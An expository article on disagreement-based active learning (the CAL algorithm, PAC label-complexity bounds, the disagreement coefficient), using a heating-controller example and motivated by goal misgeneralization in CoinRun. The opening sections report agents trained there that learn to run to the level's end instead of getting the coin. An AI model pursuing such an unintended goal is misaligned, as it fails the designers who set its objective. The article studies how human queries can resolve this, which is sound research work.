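# Querying only where hypotheses disagree: how many labels active learning needs, and what this means for separating candidate reward functions

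## The problem: learning a rule from as few labels as possible

Active learning is a branch of machine learning in which the program chooses which examples a human will label, so that it can reach a given accuracy with fewer labels. In disagreement-based active learning, the program requests a label only when two rules that both fit the labels so far would label the example differently. This family of methods goes back to an algorithm that Cohn, Atlas and Ladner published in 1994, and Hanneke's monograph *Theory of Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014) collects the theorems about it.

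The question of how many labels a learner needs also comes up when an agent has learned a goal from feedback that fits more than one goal. In the simple video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges obstacles and earns its only reward by touching a coin. In the training levels the coin is at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" fit all the feedback equally well. The two goals lead to different behavior once someone moves the coin. In the experiments of *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents trained this way often ran to the end of the level and missed the moved coin.

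Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) had an agent explore new *CoinRun* levels without any reward and work out two candidate reward functions, which turned out to match the two readings. A human can then settle which reward function the designers meant by looking at one picture for each candidate and picking the right one, which supplies a single bit of information.

One bit is enough here because there are only two candidates and the agent has already found pictures that separate them. With a thousand candidates, it could take as few as ten yes-or-no questions if every answer eliminates half of those left, or as many as 999 if every answer eliminates just one. Badly chosen questions can eliminate none. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) calls a level "non-distinguishing" if every best way of pursuing the wrong goal is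 also a best way of pursuing the right one. A CoinRun level with the coin at the far right is non-distinguishing, and a human could judge ten thousand such levels without helping the agent choose between the two goals. The problem is to work out how many questions a human must answer to settle which reward function the designers meant.

Learning theory has at least a good part of the answer for rules that sort inputs into two classes. A reward function is such a rule if it only marks each situation as rewarded or unrewarded.

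### The terms

We can illustrate all the definitions with one small example, in which a heating controller has to learn which temperatures the occupant of an office finds too warm.

An *input*, x, is something the learner must judge, here the temperature at noon. The *distribution*, D, determines how often each input occurs, here 21 degrees on many days and 30 on very few. The learner does not know D. A *label*, y, classifies an input as "too warm" or "fine", and the controller can get it only from the occupant. A *hypothesis*, h, is a rule that gives every input one of the two labels, such as "too warm above 24 degrees". The *hypothesis class*, H, is the set of rules the learner considers, such as every rule of the form "too warm above t".

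The *error* of a hypothesis is the probability that it mislabels a fresh input drawn from D. A threshold that mislabels three days in a hundred has error 0.03. The *best-in-class error*, ν, is the lowest error of any hypothesis in H. If the occupant also minds humidity, which the controller cannot measure, even the best threshold may mislabel one day in twenty, and then ν = 0.05.

A problem is *realizable* if some hypothesis in H is always right, so that ν = 0. The controller's problem is realizable if the occupant has a fixed limit, such as 23.5 degrees, and never misspeaks. In the *agnostic* setting, we don't assume that such a hypothesis exists. The occupant may be moody or careless, or may care about something that no threshold can express.

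Two numbers set the learner's target. The first, ε, is the error that the learner may have above the best hypothesis in H, and the second, δ, is the allowed probability of missing that target. The learner succeeds if it outputs a rule ĥ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error(ĥ) ≤ ν + ε.

With ν = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the controller may misjudge six days in a hundred, and one controller in twenty may do worse. Setting a target this way is called the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) framework. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, applies the same target whether the examples to label are picked at random or chosen by the learner, so the two can be compared. The *label complexity* is the number of labels a learner must request to reach the target.

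The *VC dimension*, d, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures how rich H is. It is the largest number of inputs that H can label in every possible way. Thresholds have d = 1 because they can give a single temperature either label, but no threshold makes 20 degrees too warm and 25 degrees fine. Rules of the form "fine between a and b" have d = 2. Rules that compare a weighted sum of nine measurements with a cut-off have d = 10, and are still very simple by the standards of machine learning.

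### Who picks the inputs

A *passive* learner draws inputs at random from D and gets the label of each. For example, the controller asks the occupant on randomly chosen days, whatever the weather.

An *active* learner may instead choose among real inputs that have no labels yet. In the *pool* setting, it starts with a large stock of them, such as ten years of temperature records, and uses each answer to choose the next input. In the *stream* setting, the inputs arrive in order, and the learner must decide whether to ask for each one's label before it sees the next input. For example, it must either ask the occupant today or skip that day's label. Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, state their results for pools and note that all of them hold for streams.

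A learner can also invent the inputs it asks about. With these *synthesized* queries (often called "membership queries"), the controller may ask about 23.417 degrees although no day has had that temperature. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) compares the three kinds of learner. It shows that for rules that split a plane with a straight line, a learner confined to a pool needs on the order of 1/ε labels, while one that invents its inputs needs only about log(1/ε). For "fine between a and b", even inventing inputs does not reduce the count to log(1/ε).

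Synthesized queries have two drawbacks. An invented input may be too unnatural for a human to label sensibly, which is a long-standing objection to the method. A learner that only invents inputs also gets no information about which inputs are likely under D, and in the worst case D puts all its probability on inputs the learner never queried. Wang and Dughmi therefore let their learner draw unlabelled inputs from D as well.

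All of these settings could apply to the agent in CoinRun. The pictures it stored while exploring are a pool. If it had to decide in the middle of a level whether to stop and call the overseer, it would face a stream. With a level editor, it could build the situation that best separates its candidate reward functions. The result would be an ordinary level, so the objection about unnatural inputs would be much weaker.

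Learning a threshold shows how much a learner can gain by choosing which examples to label. After some answers, the controller has a highest temperature that was fine and a lowest one that was too warm, and the threshold lies between them. A random day helps only if its temperature falls in that gap. Once the gap holds one day in a hundred, a passive learner waits about a hundred days for a useful answer, so it needs about 1/ε labels to reach accuracy ε. A learner that can choose from a pool of days asks about the day in the middle of the gap and halves the gap each time. It needs about log₂(1/ε) labels, which is seven for ε = 0.01. This reduction from about 1/ε labels to the order of log(1/ε) is called *exponential savings*, and much of the theory is about which problems allow it.

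### What random labels cost

Every such saving is relative to passive learning, so the passive cost needs a firm figure. Take the realizable case first and suppose that H has N members. A hypothesis with error above ε contradicts each random label with probability above ε, so it survives n labels with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). The chance that any bad hypothesis survives is then at most N·e^(−εn), and this drops to δ once n reaches (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε. In an infinite class the VC dimension takes over the part of ln N. The optimal number of labels is, up to a constant factor,

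(d + log(1/δ))/ε.

Proving exactly this bound took decades, because the straightforward argument leaves an extra factor of log(1/ε) on d. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) explain in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* that, for some classes, a learner that returns an arbitrary hypothesis consistent with its labels cannot avoid this factor, and that in 2016 Hanneke found a learner that does. In the latest improvement, Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) proved in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* that a simpler method is enough: splitting the labels into three equal parts, fitting one hypothesis to each part and taking a majority vote.

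A contrived distribution shows why passive learners cannot do better than d/ε. It puts nearly all the probability on one input and spreads the rest, a few times ε, over d − 1 others that H can label in every possible way. Seeing the labels of some rare inputs doesn't help the learner predict the labels of the others, so it has to see most of them. Each random draw is a rare input with probability of about ε, so seeing most of them takes on the order of d/ε draws. An active learner with a pool would need only d labels, one for each input.

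The agnostic case costs more, because one contradiction no longer disqualifies a hypothesis. The learner has to tell an error rate of ν from one of ν + ε by counting mistakes. Over n random labels, the observed error rate of a hypothesis with true error ν fluctuates by about √(ν/n), and this falls below ε only when n exceeds ν/ε². Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, settled the exact form in August 2026. Leaving out constants and the δ term, their learner's error after n labels is at most

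ν + √(νd/n) + d/n,

and there is a lower bound of the same form for every learner. Setting each of the last two terms to ε and solving for n gives the agnostic baseline, about dν/ε² + d/ε labels. Textbooks often give d/ε² instead. That is the form in which *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (2026) quotes the classical result, and it amounts to treating ν as a constant.

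For d = 10 and ε = 0.01 the two baselines come to the following:

| Best-in-class error ν | dν/ε² | d/ε | Labels, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (realizable) | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.05 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| 0.20 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 21,000 |

The noise term dominates once ν is larger than ε, and it grows faster as ε shrinks. Halving ε to 0.005 doubles the figure for the realizable case to 2,000 but raises the figure for ν = 0.05 from 6,000 to 22,000.

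These numbers are useful for comparing learners but not for planning a data set. The constants in the proofs are enormous (10⁷ for Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, 2·10⁸ for Mathiasen and colleagues), and real learners presumably do far better than these bounds. Leaving out δ matters much less, because at δ = 0.05 the term log(1/δ) adds about 3 to a d of 10.

If a learner could choose its inputs and halve a class with d = 10 as neatly as the thresholds, it would need about 10·log₂(100), or 66, labels instead of the 1,000 in the realizable case. Many classes can't be halved this neatly. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) proved that with noise, on the worst distributions, any active learner needs at least about dν²/ε² labels. For ν = 0.05 this is 250 labels, compared with 5,000 for passive learning. Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning*, has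 since shown that active learning can achieve this reduction by a factor of ν in the main term of the label count for every hypothesis class.

### Why labels are what the theory counts

The theory counts labels, rather than unlabelled inputs or computing time, because labels usually cost the most. Zhu's example is ImageNet, a collection of about 15 million photographs in 22,000 categories, which took 48,940 people in 167 countries more than two years to label. For language models, *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* estimates that good human data for the later stages of training costs more than the additional computing those stages need.

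Unlabelled inputs, by contrast, are often easy to get, because the thermometer runs anyway. Hanneke and Yang assume an inexhaustible supply of them and count only labels. They expect their methods to need a very large number of unlabelled inputs, but leave open how many. This assumption is mild for an agent that can explore a simulator overnight, and stronger when every new situation has to happen in the world first.

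For the agent with two reward functions, there is another reason, unrelated to price. More computing and more unlabelled levels can help it find situations in which "get the coin" and "go right" conflict. But the agent can't use either to learn which reward function its designers intended, because both functions fit everything it has seen, so it has to get that information from a human, one answer at a time.

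The theory leaves out computing time, but a problem that needs few labels can still need an infeasible amount of computation. One example is learning *half-spaces*, the rules that cut a space in two with a flat boundary. In the agnostic setting, the number of random labels needed grows only in proportion to the dimension of the space. Yet *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) cites lower bounds, for inputs with a Gaussian distribution, under which the computation needed to get within ε of the best half-space grows like the dimension raised to a power that increases with 1/ε. Finding a half-space that good remains computationally hard even when the learner chooses its questions.

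## Asking only where the remaining hypotheses disagree

A passive learner wastes more and more labels as the gap around the threshold narrows. *Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, 1994) avoids this waste by letting the learner draw an unlabelled input, which is easy to obtain, before deciding whether to request its label. Later authors call this algorithm CAL, after the initials of the three surnames.

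### The algorithm

CAL takes its inputs one at a time, from a stream or from a pool in random order.

1. Begin with a version space V that contains every hypothesis in H.
2. Take the next unlabelled input, x.
3. If at least two hypotheses in V label x differently, x lies in the region of disagreement. Ask for its label, and remove from V every hypothesis that gives x the other label.
4. If all hypotheses in V give x the same label, infer that label without asking and leave V as it is.
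5. Go back to step 2. When the inputs or the budget for labels run out, output any hypothesis still in V.

According to Hanneke (2015), in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms*, CAL's only principle for choosing questions is never to request a label that the learner can already deduce.

### Why the inferred labels are right

If the problem is realizable, H contains a hypothesis h* that is always right. CAL then never removes h*, and every label it infers is correct, which can be proved one input at a time.

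At the start V is all of H, so it contains h*. Suppose V still contains h* when some input x arrives. If CAL queries x, it receives the true label, which h* also gives, so h* stays in V. If CAL doesn't query x, all hypotheses in V agree on x. Since h* is one of them, the label they agree on is the true one, and CAL removes nothing. Either way, V still contains h* when the next input arrives, and the same argument applies.

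After n inputs, CAL therefore holds n correct labels for n random inputs, the same data set that a passive learner would get by requesting all n labels. In *Algorithms for Active Learning*, Hsu (2010) concludes that CAL never needs more labels than a passive learner that returns a hypothesis consistent with its data. A better passive method, such as the majority vote of three hypotheses that Rawal and Zhivotovskiy proved optimal, can also use CAL's labels, because they are the same ones it would have received by requesting them all.

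Cohn and colleagues also noted that any hypothesis in V can differ from h* only inside the region of disagreement, so its error is at most the probability that a new input lands there. The learner can estimate this probability from unlabelled inputs alone. If 4 of 1,000 new days fall where the surviving thresholds disagree, the controller's error is probably well below 1%.

### Testing for disagreement with two fits

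The learner can carry out step 3 without listing all surviving hypotheses, which would be impossible for an infinite class. It needs only a fitting procedure that takes a set of labelled inputs and either returns a hypothesis in H that agrees with all of them or reports that none exists. When x arrives, the learner runs this procedure twice on the labels so far, once with x added as positive and once with x added as negative. It requests the label only if both fits succeed.

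This gives the same decisions as step 3. If both fits succeed, the two fitted hypotheses agree with every earlier label, so both are in V, and they disagree on x. If the fit with x as positive fails, every hypothesis in V labels x negative, so the learner can infer that label. The two fits can't both fail in the realizable case, because h* always satisfies one of them.

Hsu notes that for half-spaces, each fit is a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem that computers solve quickly. This is much easier than finding the best half-space when none fits all the labels. The learner must do two fits for every input it considers, including those whose labels it doesn't request. Inferred labels never change V, so the learner can keep each fit small by using only the labels it requested.

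The test has to compare hypotheses across the whole class, not just check where a single fitted hypothesis is uncertain. Cohn and colleagues showed this with a neural network trained to classify which points of a square lie inside either of two triangles. A naive version queried points where the network's output was unclear. In one run, the first random sample contained no points from the right-hand triangle. The network then confidently labelled that whole side negative, and after ten more rounds of queries it still hadn't found that triangle.

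They could not run an exact test for networks, so they trained two on the same labels. One network labelled as few inputs as possible positive and the other as many as possible, and the learner requested labels wherever the two disagreed. This finds only part of the region of disagreement, but it helped. On a threshold rule with 25 inputs, the error fell almost exponentially with the number of labels until it dropped below 1.5%. On the more practical task of judging whether an electrical power system was at risk of overload, the gain was modest. With 2,500 labels, the error was 4.21%, compared with 4.82% when the examples to label were chosen at random.

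### A run on a thousand days

The controller from the previous section makes a good test case because we can follow every step. Take a pool of 1,000 days, numbered from the coldest (1) to the hottest (1,000), and suppose that the occupant's limit lies between day 500 and day 501. The days come up in random order. A run might begin like this:

| Draw | Day | Undecided days before the draw | What CAL does | Label |
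|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 312 | 1–1,000 | asks | fine |
| 2 | 871 | 313–1,000 | asks | too warm |
| 3 | 140 | 313–870 | infers | fine |
| 4 | 645 | 313–870 | asks | too warm |
| 5 | 902 | 313–644 | infers | too warm |
| 6 | 428 | 313–644 | asks | fine |
| 7 | 733 | 429–644 | infers | too warm |
| 8 | 56 | 429–644 | infers | fine |

After eight draws and four questions, 216 of the 992 days left in the pool are undecided, so the ninth draw has a 22% chance of leading to a question.

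This is close to what we should expect in general. CAL asks about the m-th day exactly when, among the first m days, it is either the warmest "fine" day or the coolest "too warm" day. At most two of the m days fit that description. In a random order each of them is equally likely to come last, so the probability of a question at draw m is about 2/m, which is also 22% for m = 9. The first day always needs a question, so the expected total is about

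1 + 2·(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 14.

The formula slightly overcounts the questions in the early draws, when all the days so far may be on the same side of the limit. Correcting for this gives 13.6 questions. About half of them come in the first 33 draws, and only one or two come in the last 500.

Binary search, the halving method from the previous section, would finish in about 10 questions. All three methods below end with the correct label for every day in the pool:

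| Method | Labels, pool of 1,000 | Labels, pool of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Label everything | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| CAL, on average | 14 | 27 |
| Binary search | 10 | 20 |

So CAL gets most of the benefit of binary search without having to find the middle. For large pools it needs about 1.4 times as many labels as binary search, though it can also need fewer. If only one of the thousand days was too warm, CAL asks 8.5 questions on average.

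The savings depend on the random order. If the controller goes through a steadily warming spring in calendar order, every day is the warmest so far, so it has to query the occupant daily until the first complaint.

The argument about the m-th day also works for other classes. In this example, the warmest day labelled fine and the coolest day labelled warm determine the version space, so the other labels are redundant. Hanneke shows that the probability of asking a question at draw m is at most k/m, where k is the expected size of the smallest subset of the first m labelled inputs that determines the same version space. For some classes k stays small and for others it grows with m, which is why the number of questions varies so much between problems. The disagreement coefficient, described in the next section, predicts that number.

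### Mellow and aggressive rules

In *Two faces of active learning*, Dasgupta calls a rule like CAL *mellow* because it queries any input whose label it can't infer, however little the label would narrow the remaining hypotheses. An *aggressive* rule looks for highly informative inputs. Binary search is aggressive because it always picks the day that halves the gap. In the run above, CAL could just as well query day 429, where the answer "fine" would shrink the gap from 216 days to 215.

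CAL can use many more labels than necessary because it queries whichever undecided input comes next, regardless of how many hypotheses the answer could eliminate. Hsu gives the example of half-spaces whose boundary passes through the centre of a sphere, with inputs spread evenly over its surface. There is always a question that eliminates a constant fraction of the bad hypotheses, but CAL needs roughly √d times as many labels as necessary in d dimensions, or about ten times as many in 100 dimensions. An agent with a thousand candidate reward functions could fare worse, because CAL accepts even a question that can eliminate only one of them.

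One reason to still use a mellow rule is that it takes less computation. Two fits are enough to find out whether an input is informative, but finding the most informative one means estimating how many hypotheses each possible answer would remove. One aggressive algorithm has a better label bound than CAL, but Hsu describes it as computationally intractable in general.

The other reason is that CAL ends up with a label, requested or inferred, for every input it has seen, so its data remain a random sample. A learner that picks its inputs and ignores the rest may train on an unrepresentative sample. Dasgupta gives an example of how this can fail, with inputs in four groups on a line, where the two outer groups hold 90% of the probability and no threshold classifies every input correctly. The learner starts with a few random labels, which probably all come from the outer groups, and then repeatedly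 asks about the input nearest its current threshold. These inputs all fall in one of the inner groups. The learner settles on a threshold with an error of 5%, although another has an error of 2.5%. More labels won't correct this, because it never asks about the other inner group.

Dasgupta was surprised that mellow rules achieve exponential savings in labels in a wide range of cases, since one might expect them to save a constant factor at best. A later section covers aggressive algorithms that keep such guarantees.

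### What one wrong answer does

The proof that CAL's labels are right assumes that every answer matches h*. Suppose the occupant makes one mistake in the run above, calling day 428 too warm at the sixth draw. CAL removes every threshold above day 428, including the true one. Days 313 to 427 remain undecided, and the occupant correctly calls each of them fine when asked, so the controller ends up with a threshold just below day 428. It then mislabels days 428 to 500, an error of 7.3%.

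CAL cannot detect this. It never requests labels for days 429 to 500, because all the surviving thresholds classify them as too warm. It also never receives a label that contradicts every surviving hypothesis, because it requests a label only when each possible answer fits at least one of them. Hsu calls the assumption of a perfect hypothesis a "self-fulfilling delusion" for this reason. The estimate of the error from unlabelled days also fails, because the share of undecided days shrinks to zero while the true error stays at 7.3%.

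A passive learner with all 1,000 labels would easily recover from the same error. It would find that no threshold fits every label and could choose the one that contradicts the fewest. The true threshold contradicts only the label of day 428, whereas the one CAL chose contradicts 72 labels. CAL needs so few labels because it skips the redundant ones, which would have revealed the error.

A wrong answer is also quite likely. If the occupant gets one answer in twenty wrong, a run of 14 questions contains at least one wrong answer about half the time. The error rate may be higher than that, because CAL's questions cluster near the limit, where the occupant is least sure. Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006), in *Agnostic Active Learning*, call most active learning strategies "noise seeking" on many natural problems, because the most informative inputs are often the ones with the least reliable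 labels.

CAL can discard the best threshold even when the human makes no mistake. If the occupant minds humidity as well as heat, and calls a muggy 21-degree day too warm, CAL discards every threshold above 21 degrees. The best threshold may be among them, even if it is right on 19 days out of 20.

The CoinRun agent has two candidate reward functions, so it has only one question to ask. If the human clicks on the wrong picture, the agent keeps "go to the right-hand end" and discards "get the coin". Only one candidate is then left, so no level can produce a disagreement, and the agent never asks another question that could correct the mistake.

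The weak point is that a single contradiction removes a hypothesis. Balcan and colleagues, and later Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni in *A general agnostic active learning algorithm*, still request labels only where the remaining hypotheses disagree, but they discard a hypothesis only once it has done worse than its rivals by more than chance would explain.

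## Predicting the number of queries from the disagreement coefficient

CAL needed only about 14 labels for a thousand days because the region of disagreement shrank quickly. For other classes it shrinks slowly, and CAL must query a large share of the inputs it sees. In 2007 Hanneke proposed the *disagreement coefficient*, θ, which predicts how quickly the region shrinks. The predictions below assume the realizable case, with every answer correct.

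### Distance, balls and the coefficient

The *distance* between two hypotheses is the probability that they label a fresh input differently. In the realizable case, a hypothesis's distance from h* is simply its error. The *ball* B(h*, r) contains every hypothesis in H whose distance from h* is at most r. DIS(V) stands for the region of disagreement of a set V of hypotheses, and P(DIS(V)) for the probability that a fresh input lands in it. The disagreement coefficient is then

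θ(ε) = the supremum, over all r > ε, of P(DIS(B(h*, r))) / r,

or 1 if that comes out smaller.

Each hypothesis in the ball mislabels at most a share r of the inputs, but different hypotheses may mislabel different inputs, so the share that at least one of them mislabels can be much larger than r. θ is the largest ratio of that share to r, over all radii r above ε. Suppose r is 1%. If all the hypotheses make their mistakes on the same 1% of inputs, the region of disagreement is that 1% and the ratio is 1. If their mistakes together cover every input, the ratio is 100.

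The labels CAL requests rule out hypotheses with large errors, but how many more it requests depends on the size of the region of disagreement. If the disagreement coefficient θ is small, this region must be small once those hypotheses are gone. The region's probability is at most 1, so θ(ε) is at most 1/ε. When θ(ε) is near that limit, the theory does not guarantee any savings in labels.

### From the coefficient to a number of labels

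Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz (2010), in *Active Learning*, give a short proof for a finite class H, using a batch version of CAL. In each round, the algorithm draws inputs until k of them fall in the region of disagreement, requests those k labels, and then removes the hypotheses that the labels contradict. Let N be the number of hypotheses in H, n the number of rounds, and p the probability of the region of disagreement at the start of a round.

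1. All surviving hypotheses agree with h* outside the region, so they make all their mistakes inside it. A hypothesis with error above p/(2θ) therefore mislabels more than a share 1/(2θ) of the inputs in the region.
2. The k inputs are a random sample from the region, so such a hypothesis survives the batch with probability at most (1 − 1/(2θ))ᵏ, which is less than e^(−k/(2θ)). With k = 2θ·ln(nN/δ), the probability that any of them survives is at most δ/n.
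3. The remaining hypotheses all lie within p/(2θ) of h*. By the definition of θ, their region of disagreement has probability at most θ · p/(2θ) = p/2.

Each batch thus halves the region of disagreement, and with it the radius of the ball that holds the version space. After log₂(1/ε) rounds the region has probability at most ε, and so does the error of every hypothesis left. The total is

2θ · log₂(1/ε) · ln(nN/δ) labels.

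θ matters only at radii above ε, because the learner has reached its target once all remaining hypotheses are within ε of h*. The bound also covers ordinary CAL, because on the same inputs CAL requests a subset of the labels that the batch version requests. CAL removes hypotheses after every answer, so it can infer some of those labels instead of requesting them.

For an infinite class, the second step needs a different count. Within the region, the learner faces a small passive problem: it has to rule out every hypothesis that mislabels more than a share 1/(2θ) of the inputs there. The standard passive bound for an arbitrary consistent hypothesis, with ε replaced by 1/(2θ), gives about θ·d·log θ labels, plus a smaller term to make all the rounds succeed together. Multiplying by the number of rounds gives CAL's label complexity in the realizable case, up to constants and the δ term:

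θ(ε) · log(1/ε) · (d log θ(ε) + log log(1/ε)).

Hanneke's 2014 monograph gives a version of this bound that also allows for noise. If θ(ε) stays below a fixed value as ε shrinks, halving the error takes about the same number of additional labels each time, whereas a passive learner has to double its total number of labels.

Such a guarantee can be much higher than the number of labels CAL needs, as in the example of the thousand days. There are 1,001 possible thresholds, and θ is 2, as shown below. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the finite-class formula gives ten batches of 49 labels, or 490 in all, which is 35 times the 14 that CAL needs on average. For a million days and ε = 0.000001, it gives 1,600 labels, about 60 times the 27 that CAL needs. Although the formula overstates the count, it correctly predicts that the number of labels grows slowly, giving only about three times as many labels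 for a thousand times as many days.

A small θ helps passive learners too. The straightforward argument for passive learning gives a bound with an extra factor of log(1/ε). A bound that Hanneke credits to Giné and Koltchinskii replaces that factor with log θ. When θ is bounded, any hypothesis that fits all the labels in a random sample is therefore about as good as the majority votes that achieve the optimal rate in general.

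### Thresholds, intervals and half-spaces

For thresholds, a hypothesis within distance r of h* can set the limit too high or too low, and either way it mislabels at most a share r of the days. The ball's region of disagreement consists of two strips, one on each side of the true limit, with total probability at most 2r. So θ is at most 2 for every distribution, and exactly 2 unless the true limit lies at the very edge of the range.

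Suppose next that the occupant also dislikes the cold, so that the controller has to learn a rule of the form "fine between a and b". Let w be the share of days that are fine. Hanneke (2011), in *Rates of convergence in active learning*, works out θ for this class by treating small and large radii separately:

- If r is smaller than w, a hypothesis in the ball must overlap the true range, and each of its ends lies within r of the true end. Two ends can each move in two directions, so the region has probability at most 4r.
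- If r is larger than w, the ball also contains rules that miss the true range entirely and call a few other days fine instead. These other days could be anywhere, so the region of disagreement is the whole range of temperatures, and the ratio is 1/r, which is close to 1/w when r is just above w.

So θ is at most the larger of 1/w and 4. If half of all days are fine, θ is 4. If one day in a hundred is fine, θ is 100, although the class and its VC dimension are the same. The controller needs more queries when fine days are rare because, until it finds one, it cannot rule out a short fine range anywhere. If the range is empty, active learning no longer reduces the number of labels needed, as the next section explains.

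The third standard example is Hsu's from the previous section, half-spaces through the centre of a sphere with evenly spread inputs. In d dimensions the VC dimension of this class is d, and Hanneke reports that, for more than two dimensions,

(π/4)·√d ≤ θ ≤ π·√d.

The factor √d comes from the geometry of high-dimensional spheres. Tilting the boundary by a small angle changes the labels in two thin wedges, whose total probability is the angle divided by π in every dimension. But the boundary can tilt in any direction, so the region of disagreement is a band along the entire boundary. In high dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies close to any equator, so a band of fixed width contains a larger share of the inputs as d grows.

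For d = 10, θ lies between 2.5 and 9.9, and the table uses the upper value. It omits constants and the log log term, which would add roughly a tenth in the two lower rows.

| Target ε | Passive, d/ε | CAL, θ·log(1/ε)·d log θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 1,600 |
| 0.000001 | 10,000,000 | 3,200 |

The formula predicts no savings at an error of 1%, savings of a factor of about six at 0.1%, and a factor of about three thousand at one in a million. The true constants would change the error at which savings begin, possibly by a lot. A user who accepts 1% error therefore can't conclude much from exponential savings in theory, at least for a class like this one.

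### What makes the coefficient large or small

θ depends on the hypothesis class, the distribution D and h*, and changing any one of them can change θ substantially.

For half-spaces, the main condition is that D has a density, so that it does not concentrate probability on single points or on a surface. Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv (2014), in *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, cite results showing that any density makes θ(ε) grow more slowly than 1/ε, so CAL needs fewer labels than passive learning once ε is small enough. If the density is also bounded, is zero outside a bounded region, and is continuous at some point in that region on the true half-space's boundary, then θ(ε) stays below a constant that depends on where the boundary lies. If the boundary cuts off only a thin corner of the inputs, positive labels are rare and θ can be large, as it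 is for short intervals.

Moderate changes to the distribution can increase the disagreement coefficient θ only by a limited factor. For a finite data set, giving each input a weight between 1 and λ multiplies θ by at most λ². For example, if some days count twice as much as others, a coefficient of 2 can rise to at most 8.

A finite class has a coefficient of at most the number of its hypotheses. With h* and a single rival, θ is 1, because the region of disagreement is exactly the set of inputs on which the rival is wrong. Each further rival adds at most 1. This is the situation of the CoinRun agent, whose two candidate reward functions give θ = 1. A thousand candidates could push θ to about a thousand, but only if each rival differs from the intended function in situations of its own. If the rivals err in the same situations, θ stays small however many there are. (The largest value that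 θ can take for a class, over all distributions and all choices of h*, is the star number of the next section.)

For decision trees, a small change in the rules of the class can alter θ. A decision tree tests one feature of an input at a time, such as "is the temperature above 24 degrees?" and then "is the humidity above 60%?", until it reaches a leaf that holds a label. Earlier work had shown only that θ is finite for trees on continuous inputs under a uniform distribution. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues, 2026) gives the first explicit bound. If n inputs form a regular grid and no path through the tree tests the same feature twice, θ is at most on the order of (ln n)^h, where h is the height of the tree. The paper also proves a lower bound with an exponent smaller by one.

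An office with 100 levels of temperature and 100 of humidity shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose h* calls all 10,000 combinations fine. A tree that tests each feature once can differ from h* by calling one corner of the grid too warm, for example everything that is both hot and humid. The rectangles in that corner that each cover at most 1% of the grid range from long and flat to tall and narrow, so together they cover more, about 5.6%, which is r·(1 + ln(1/r)) for r = 0.01. The four corners together cover at most 22%, so the ratio at this radius is at most 22.

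If a tree may test temperature twice, it can test whether temperature is at least 24 and then whether it is at most 24, which singles out one column of the grid. Each column is 1% of the grid, and the columns together cover all of it, so θ is at least 100. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues prove that when trees can repeat a feature, θ grows at least like n^(1/m) for m features, whatever the data. θ also depends on which inputs are in the data. If temperature and humidity always rise together, all the inputs lie on a diagonal. The tests "temperature at least i" and "humidity at most i" then single out one input without repeating a feature, and θ is n, the largest value possible.

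They combine their bound with a new algorithm, which also tolerates wrong answers, and prove that the number of labels grows only as a power of ln n. But the power is large. One factor in the bound is (ln n)^(2h + 2), where h is the height of the tree. For trees of height three and a million inputs, this factor is over a billion, so labelling every input would take fewer labels than the bound allows. The analysis also shows which trees and data sets rule out a small disagreement coefficient, which is probably more useful than the label count.

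### Counting through version space compression

Without using θ, Wiener and colleagues predict how many questions CAL asks. They use k from the previous section's k/m rule, which is the size of the smallest subset of the labelled inputs that determines the version space. They call it the *version space compression set size*, written n̂. For the thousand days, it is 2.

The labels that CAL requests determine the version space, so it must request at least n̂ of them. Wiener and colleagues prove that, with high probability, it requests at most the largest n̂ that occurs during the run, times some logarithmic factors. Hanneke later removed one of these factors, using the fact that the region of disagreement can only shrink as labels arrive.

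Bounds that use θ are sometimes too high by a factor of the VC dimension, d. Suppose there are ten equally likely inputs and H contains all 1,024 ways of labelling them. CAL queries each input once, so it needs ten labels, and n̂ never exceeds ten. Each hypothesis that differs from h* on one input is at distance 1/10 from it. Together, these ten hypotheses put every input in the disagreement region, so θ = 10. The VC dimension is also 10. For ε = 0.01 the formula gives over a thousand labels, because it multiplies θ by d even though both values come from the same ten inputs.

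Intervals show another kind of slack. Suppose that one day in a hundred is fine. The controller has to query every day until it sees the first fine one, which takes about 100 queries. After that, at most four labels determine the version space: those of the coolest and warmest fine days seen so far and of their nearest neighbours outside that range. The probability of a query at draw m is then at most 4/m. Over the rest of a million days, this adds at most about 40 queries, for a total of about 140.

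The formula with θ = 100, d = 2 and ε = 0.000001 gives about 16,000 queries because it multiplies the ratio at the worst radius by the number of rounds, even though the ratio falls from 100 to 4 once the remaining hypotheses are less than w away from h*. The general bound from n̂ is loose for a similar reason, though less so, because it multiplies the largest n̂ by a logarithm. The low figure of 140 comes from adding the probabilities draw by draw, which is possible here because intervals are simple.

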